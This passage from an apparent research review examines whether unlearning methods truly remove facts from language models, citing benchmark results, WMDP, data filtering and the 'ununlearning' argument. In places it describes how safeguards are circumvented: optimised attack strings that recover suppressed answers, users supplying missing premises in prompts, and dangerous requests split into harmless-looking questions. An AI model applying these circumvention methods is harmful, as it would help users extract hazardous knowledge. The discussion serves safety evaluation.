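| Gemma, SimNPO | 0.419 / 0.898 | 0.809 / 0.790 | 0.687 / 0.905 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent with retention | 0.107 / 0.976 | 0.208 / 0.940 | 0.491 / 0.948 |
| Gemma, NPO with retention | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.999 / 0.196 | 0.583 / 0.844 |

SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and "with retention" means the method also trains the model on facts it should keep. Plain NPO scored much like gradient ascent.

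The cut always broke more chains than removing the targets alone. The best trade-off came from NPO with retention on Qwen, where the forgetting score rose from 0.555 to 0.883 and the share of unchanged answers fell only from 0.948 to 0.891.

Removing every supporting fact sometimes badly damaged the model. Gradient ascent reached a perfect forgetting score on Gemma, but every nearby answer changed and the score on a separate reasoning test fell from 0.814 to zero. With the cut, the reasoning score was 0.698. The perfect forgetting score means little, because a model that answers every question wrongly breaks every chain. Qwen's reasoning scores barely changed under any of the three approaches.

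Part of the cut's advantage on Qwen comes from more training. When the researchers expanded the targets-only set to 236 examples, the same number as in the cut, gradient ascent's forgetting score rose from 0.799 to 0.871. The cut's 0.926 is still better, but the gap is less than half its original size. The cut also left fewer nearby answers unchanged, 0.745 against 0.857 for the larger targets-only set. Under NPO with retention, the cut kept a clearer advantage, at 0.883 against 0.716.

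### Missed chains and mispriced facts

DUMIC can break only the chains that its search finds. On Gemma, the search produced 1,376 usable chains, about half as many as the 2,794 that the researchers found in the extracted facts. On Qwen, it produced 2,618, compared with 3,197 in the extracted facts. It found no chains for seven of Gemma's targets and four of Qwen's. The incomplete search may help explain the lower scores on Gemma.

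Qwen's targets have about 32 chains each. Gradient ascent scores 0.926. If unbroken chains accounted for the whole shortfall from a perfect score of 1, two or three chains would remain intact for a typical target, and one is enough to deduce the target.

The results also get worse as the list of targets grows. On Qwen, the average forgetting score across the five methods was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The researchers suggest that the search covers the additional targets less well.

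Confidence is a rough stand-in for the value of a fact. A model may be certain of something trivial and less sure of something that matters a great deal to users. The penalty for removing a fact also doesn't depend on how many other useful deductions the fact supports. The confidence filter narrows the range of penalties further. If it admits facts with an entropy of up to 1, the highest limit the researchers consider, every penalty lies between about 0.5 and 1. DUMIC will then usually choose close to the smallest possible number of facts, whatever those facts are.

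The score for nearby answers does not capture this loss well because it excludes each target's supporting facts. In the Weasley example, the model could forget who both of Ginny's parents are without lowering the score for that target. Wu and colleagues' accuracy measure is stricter because it penalises the loss of any supporting fact outside the best-matching minimal set.

### Removing related facts without listing them

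A different approach avoids the search altogether. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UIPE*, start from a hospital patient called John. A model that has lost the fact that John has diabetes may still know that he takes insulin regularly and that insulin treats diabetes. They argue that training changes a model's weights in similar directions for related facts, so gradient ascent on the diagnosis already weakens the fact about insulin a little. UIPE exaggerates that change. If gradient ascent moves the weights by v, UIPE uses

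new weights = original + (1 + α)v

where α sets how much further the weights move.

In their motivating experiment, Wang and colleagues taught Llama-2-7b facts about 12 invented people. Gradient ascent removed the target facts less completely when the model had also learned related facts. An earlier version of the paper reports that removal improved when they unlearned the related facts too, with little difference in the model's general usefulness.

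This agrees with the case for deep unlearning, but it does not show that the model was deducing the targets. The researchers wrote the related facts to follow from the targets, so those facts may not imply the targets. They may instead have restated the same information, so that the model learned it more firmly. UIPE also cannot distinguish supporting facts from merely similar ones, so it does not guarantee breaking any particular chain of inference.

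### Asking the model to do the reasoning

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tests unlearning with direct, reversed and multi-step questions about facts drawn mainly from Wikidata, a public database. On Llama-3-8B, the unlearning method NPO scored 0.635 for forgetting on direct questions, but only 0.406 on multi-step questions and 0.209 on reversed ones. This supports the finding that direct questions overstate how well unlearning methods work.

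The paper's own method, NEDS, works in almost the opposite way to DUMIC. It suppresses the target while training the model to keep up to ten closely related facts, some of which may imply the target. NEDS scored 1.000 on both direct and multi-step questions. But many of the multi-step questions use the target as a step towards another fact, such as the nationality of a film's director when the model has lost the director's name. A model can fail such a question and still hold enough facts for someone to work out who the director was. Another reason for caution about the perfect score is that a later experiment in the same paper retrained NEDS on the same model and reported only 0.062 on direct questions.

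The August 2026 benchmark in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* shows that how much accuracy unlearning removes also depends on the form of the question. On Llama-3.1-8B, the task vector method removed 63.5 per cent of the model's original accuracy on questions that follow a simple chain of facts, but only 27.6 per cent on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence to a false premise. Indirect questions were not always harder to suppress than direct ones. Gradient ascent removed 72.0 per cent of accuracy on direct questions and 88.6 per cent on the backward ones, but only 33.3 per cent on questions that the model can answer by elimination. Elimination questions may give away part of the answer by narrowing the alternatives.

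Both benchmarks require the unlearned model to do the reasoning itself, so it may answer wrongly because unlearning has damaged its reasoning, even though the supporting facts are still in place. A model in that state would still fail the test for deep unlearning.

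## What does this imply for removing dangerous knowledge?

The deep unlearning experiments used family relations and general facts, so their implications for dangerous knowledge are inferred. They suggest that a model could fail every direct question about a dangerous subject and still contain enough information for someone to work out the answers. How much that matters depends on what makes a person or a model dangerous, and we can learn little about that from family relations.

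### How researchers test removal

Researchers usually test the removal of dangerous knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). To avoid helping attackers, experts wrote the questions about knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous information, resembles it or forms part of it, rather than about that information itself. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. Researchers hope unlearning will bring a model's WMDP score close to that level and barely change its score on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects.

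Li and colleagues also built an unlearning method, CUT. It compares the model's internal activity under prompts that call it a novice in a subject and prompts that call it an expert. It then trains the model to shift its activity towards the novice pattern on hazardous text and keep it unchanged on Wikipedia text. On Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, the biology score fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. Scores were similar on 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues had judged too sensitive to publish, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the sensitive ones.

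Li and colleagues infer that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. They are more cautious about high scores, since a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them. However, a model with a low score may be able to work out the missing facts from others it still has. The test wouldn't detect this, because it scores the answer letter the model rates most likely immediately after the question, which leaves no room for step-by-step reasoning. Zephyr-7B's college biology score fell only from 65.3 to 64.6 per cent after unlearning, so it kept many facts from which the removed ones might be deduced.

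WMDP therefore tests whether a model still holds the facts in its questions, but not whether those facts follow from the rest of what the model knows. It is better than testing a single target fact, because many of its questions cover steps toward dangerous knowledge. But if no question covers a supporting fact, an unlearning method can leave that fact in the model without affecting the score.

### Scores that err in both directions

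The scores are hard to trust even as a measure of what a model directly knows. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that common tests can make unlearning look worse or better than it is.

One common test searches for a string of text that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when the string is added before each question. Feng and colleagues calculate that a 100-token string can carry about 1,500 bits, and that the correct answers obtained this way on WMDP's biology questions amount to about 1,430 bits. The string might therefore be supplying the answers rather than recovering knowledge that remains in the model.

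The calculation shows only that the string could hold the answers, but their experiment is more persuasive. They optimised a string on a small model that had memorised the test, then gave it to the ordinary version of the same model. That version's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent, although it had not undergone any unlearning. Some of the rise may come from better guessing, since O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46 per cent on the biology questions.

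How much knowledge a model appears to retain after unlearning also depends on the form of the answer. With an attack string in place, an unlearned model picked the right letter 53.9 per cent of the time, but when it had to write the answer out, it was right only 26.3 per cent of the time. Multiple-choice tests can also overstate how well unlearning worked. In another of Feng and colleagues' tests, NPO looked slightly successful when the model chose among letters, yet it tended to make correct written answers easier to extract than before unlearning.

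*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 unlearning methods on WMDP and likewise concluded that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success. This measure also misses damage to the model, because some methods leave it able to pick an option but unable to write a sensible answer on related subjects.

Some tests still do not account for these criticisms. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) judged the removal of hazardous knowledge by accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, using two small models, Zephyr-7B and Phi-1.5B.

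### The argument in four steps

The case that deep unlearning would be very hard for dangerous knowledge runs as follows:

1. Dangerous conclusions often rest on ordinary science.
2. Breaking every derivation of them may therefore cost legitimate knowledge.
3. What one can derive depends on the rules of inference, so a model that reasons better can deduce more from the same facts.
4. A user or a web search can supply a missing premise, and no change to the model's weights prevents this.

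### Ordinary science and practical skill

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge, such as a specific fact, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge. For example, a model that has lost a method of attacking software might rebuild it from basic programming concepts. They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning because the records to remove can be identified. Their paper is a review and an argument, and it includes no experiment in which a model rebuilds a removed capability.

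One reply is that much dangerous capability is practical skill, such as handling equipment or noticing and fixing a procedure that has gone wrong, which does not follow from a few facts. The deep unlearning framework represents facts as triples like (Camila, child, Wyatt), so it cannot express such skills. If skill and materials are the main obstacles to an attack, it matters less that someone can deduce a removed fact. But it then also matters less whether the model knows the fact at all, so this reply weakens the case for unlearning as well as the objection to it.

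Li and colleagues answer a version of this reply about materials and equipment. They argue that automation and outsourcing may make laboratory work easier to obtain, and that some knowledge helps people get around the remaining obstacles. They also tried to include some practical know-how in WMDP, such as how to troubleshoot experiments. The reply seems weakest for computer security, where the end product is code and a model with the right tools can test its own attempts.

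### The cost to legitimate knowledge

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with an example. Suppose a model represents a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. The developer wants to prevent the model from reasoning about tigers. Deleting the concept of a tiger is not enough, because a user can describe one as a big striped cat.

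Any deletion that keeps the model from working out what a tiger is also removes its understanding of another animal. The developer could delete "big" or "striped", but the model would then no longer understand zebras. If the developer instead deleted "cat" along with one of its features, the model would still understand zebras but no longer understand cats.

CUT caused losses of this kind although it doesn't target derivations. The table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy in per cent before and after unlearning. One run removed hazardous knowledge of both biology and computer security, and separate runs removed the three school subjects.

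| Removed | Score on it | Related subject | Score on related subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology hazards | 65.5 → 29.3 | Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 |
| Computer security hazards | 42.9 → 24.9 | Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 |
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 |
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 |

The model ended up answering virology questions no better than guessing. Removing its knowledge of law also removed most of its knowledge of jurisprudence, whereas removing physics hardly affected mathematics, so how much related knowledge is lost depends a great deal on the subject removed.

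These losses do not show how much legitimate knowledge deep unlearning would have to remove. Some of them occurred because Wikipedia text gave CUT little guidance about which virology to keep, so a more precise method might keep more. But CUT also left many possible premises alone, and blocking every derivation could require removing some of those. Finding the minimum would require a complete list of the rules by which some biological facts imply others, which nobody has.

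Li and colleagues did not try to remove knowledge of chemistry hazards, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general abilities. Barez and colleagues point out that the loss can itself create risks. For instance, a model that no longer understands software vulnerabilities may fail to notice and avoid them when it writes code.

Developers can limit the damage to useful knowledge. Li and colleagues think some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, is of little use for defence, so developers can remove it without losing much. They also suggest giving the public an unlearned model and letting approved researchers use the original. That protects the researchers' work, but students and anyone else without approval would still lose the ordinary science.

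### Better reasoning from the same facts

The deductive closure Ω(K, R) depends on the rules R, so a removal that passes the test today can fail it once someone discovers another valid rule for reasoning from the remaining facts, even though the model has not changed.

Anyone can deduce family relations, but in an advanced science the user may be a novice who relies on the model to reason. In that case, the model's reasoning ability matters much more than it does for privacy.

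As a harmless example, suppose you have a list of distances from an unnamed city to several known cities. Three distances are normally enough to fix its position on the globe, but you can't use them to identify the city without knowing some geometry.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could do something similar. They gave five famous cities code names and trained GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of their distances and directions from other cities. All the other cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no statement gave a hidden city's real name. The model still named the right city 56 per cent of the time, without writing out any reasoning. It could also use what it had inferred, for example to answer questions about the food people eat in that city.

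The experiment matters for unlearning because the model inferred the missing fact during training. Even if a developer deletes every statement of a dangerous fact from the training text, the model may still learn it.

But the ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 could often write down a simple mathematical function after seeing examples of its inputs and outputs, but it struggled with more complicated functions. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage the much harder inferences that would matter for safety. They also trained the models on thousands of examples that all gave evidence of the hidden facts, whereas real clues would be scattered among irrelevant text.

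GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, and today's models reason far better than either. The 2024 results are therefore a poor guide to what current models cannot infer. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later work in which models could describe the behaviour researchers were training them to display. This also involves inferring something unstated from training examples.

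Long derivations are still error-prone. If each step is right 90 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step derivation succeeds about 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 82 per cent of the time, so a modest improvement in reliability can make a derivation that usually fails succeed most of the time. A user who can recognise a wrong answer can also try again. Recognising one in laboratory science often takes equipment and expertise, so errors probably offer more protection there than in mathematics or programming.

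Deep unlearning doesn't account for any of this, because it treats a 20-step derivation the same as a one-step one. A standard for dangerous knowledge should probably give some weight to how likely a derivation is to succeed, as Wei and colleagues' scoring does for general facts.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

A developer can filter dangerous knowledge out of the training text instead of removing it from a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They first used another model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to WMDP's biology questions. Their strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents for the main stage of training. A more selective version, for the last stage, used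 a classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged each answer without seeing the others. The researchers noticed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, although one would expect filtering to weaken the models mostly in legitimate biology. Further training can often restore knowledge that unlearning has removed, but the filtered models resisted such retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

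Filtering whole documents also happens to help with deep unlearning, because it removes supporting facts that are in the same documents as the dangerous ones. But the filter selects documents by terms and topics without checking what the remaining text implies, so ordinary science that uses none of the listed terms stays in. Filtered models answer WMDP questions badly, but the results don't show whether a strong reasoner could derive the answers from the facts these models did learn.

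### Premises from outside the model

Neither unlearning nor filtering controls what users tell a model. Let C be the facts in the prompt, including any that the model finds through a web search. To prevent the deduction, the developer would need

t ∉ Ω((K \ U) ∪ C, R)

After the developer chooses U, the user chooses C. In the ten-fact case, removing {t, a, c} left the model with the fact that Camila is married to Xavier, so a user can restore the derivation by adding that Xavier is Wyatt's father.

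Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". They argue that it defeats even perfect unlearning, since a model that never saw the forbidden knowledge can still use it when it appears in the prompt. Their paper has no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues later tested the argument with 1,000 multiple-choice questions they wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

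That test was easy because the abstract contained the answer. It shows that filtered models can read about a subject they were never taught, but not that they can combine premises from several sources into a new conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues also note that anyone who can give a model a search tool could do the search themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is persuasive when one page holds the whole answer, but less so when the answer is spread across many technical papers that a novice could not find or combine.

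A developer who runs the model on its own servers can even benefit from the model's ability to read unfamiliar material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge and withholding it from everyone else.

### What partial removal can do

Making a derivation harder doesn't count as success in deep unlearning, but it has some value when the knowledge is dangerous because it adds delay and expense. A user who has to identify the missing premises, find them and check the model's reasoning needs some of the expertise that the model was supposed to provide.

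Li and colleagues ran an automated search for attack strings on two questions, one in biology and one in computer security. With the original version of a 34-billion-weight model, the search obtained answers in fewer than 50 steps. With the unlearned version, it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. Two questions are weak evidence, and Feng and colleagues' results show that a stronger search can at least raise multiple-choice scores. Still, the extra effort an attacker needs is a more useful measure of misuse risk than a pass or fail.

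Barez and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, see unlearning as one safeguard among several. Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers must also screen prompts and answers, though they expect screening to be imperfect. Users can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions, and a refusal can reveal which information is sensitive. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful text, stopped their filtered models from using the answers in the abstracts.

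Screening is dependable only while the developer controls the model. Once people can download the weights, they can switch off any filter, so the developer relies more on the model not having the dangerous knowledge. Some safeguards work outside the model. Li and colleagues recommend screening all orders for synthetic DNA, which can stop a dangerous order regardless of how the customer learned what to ask for.
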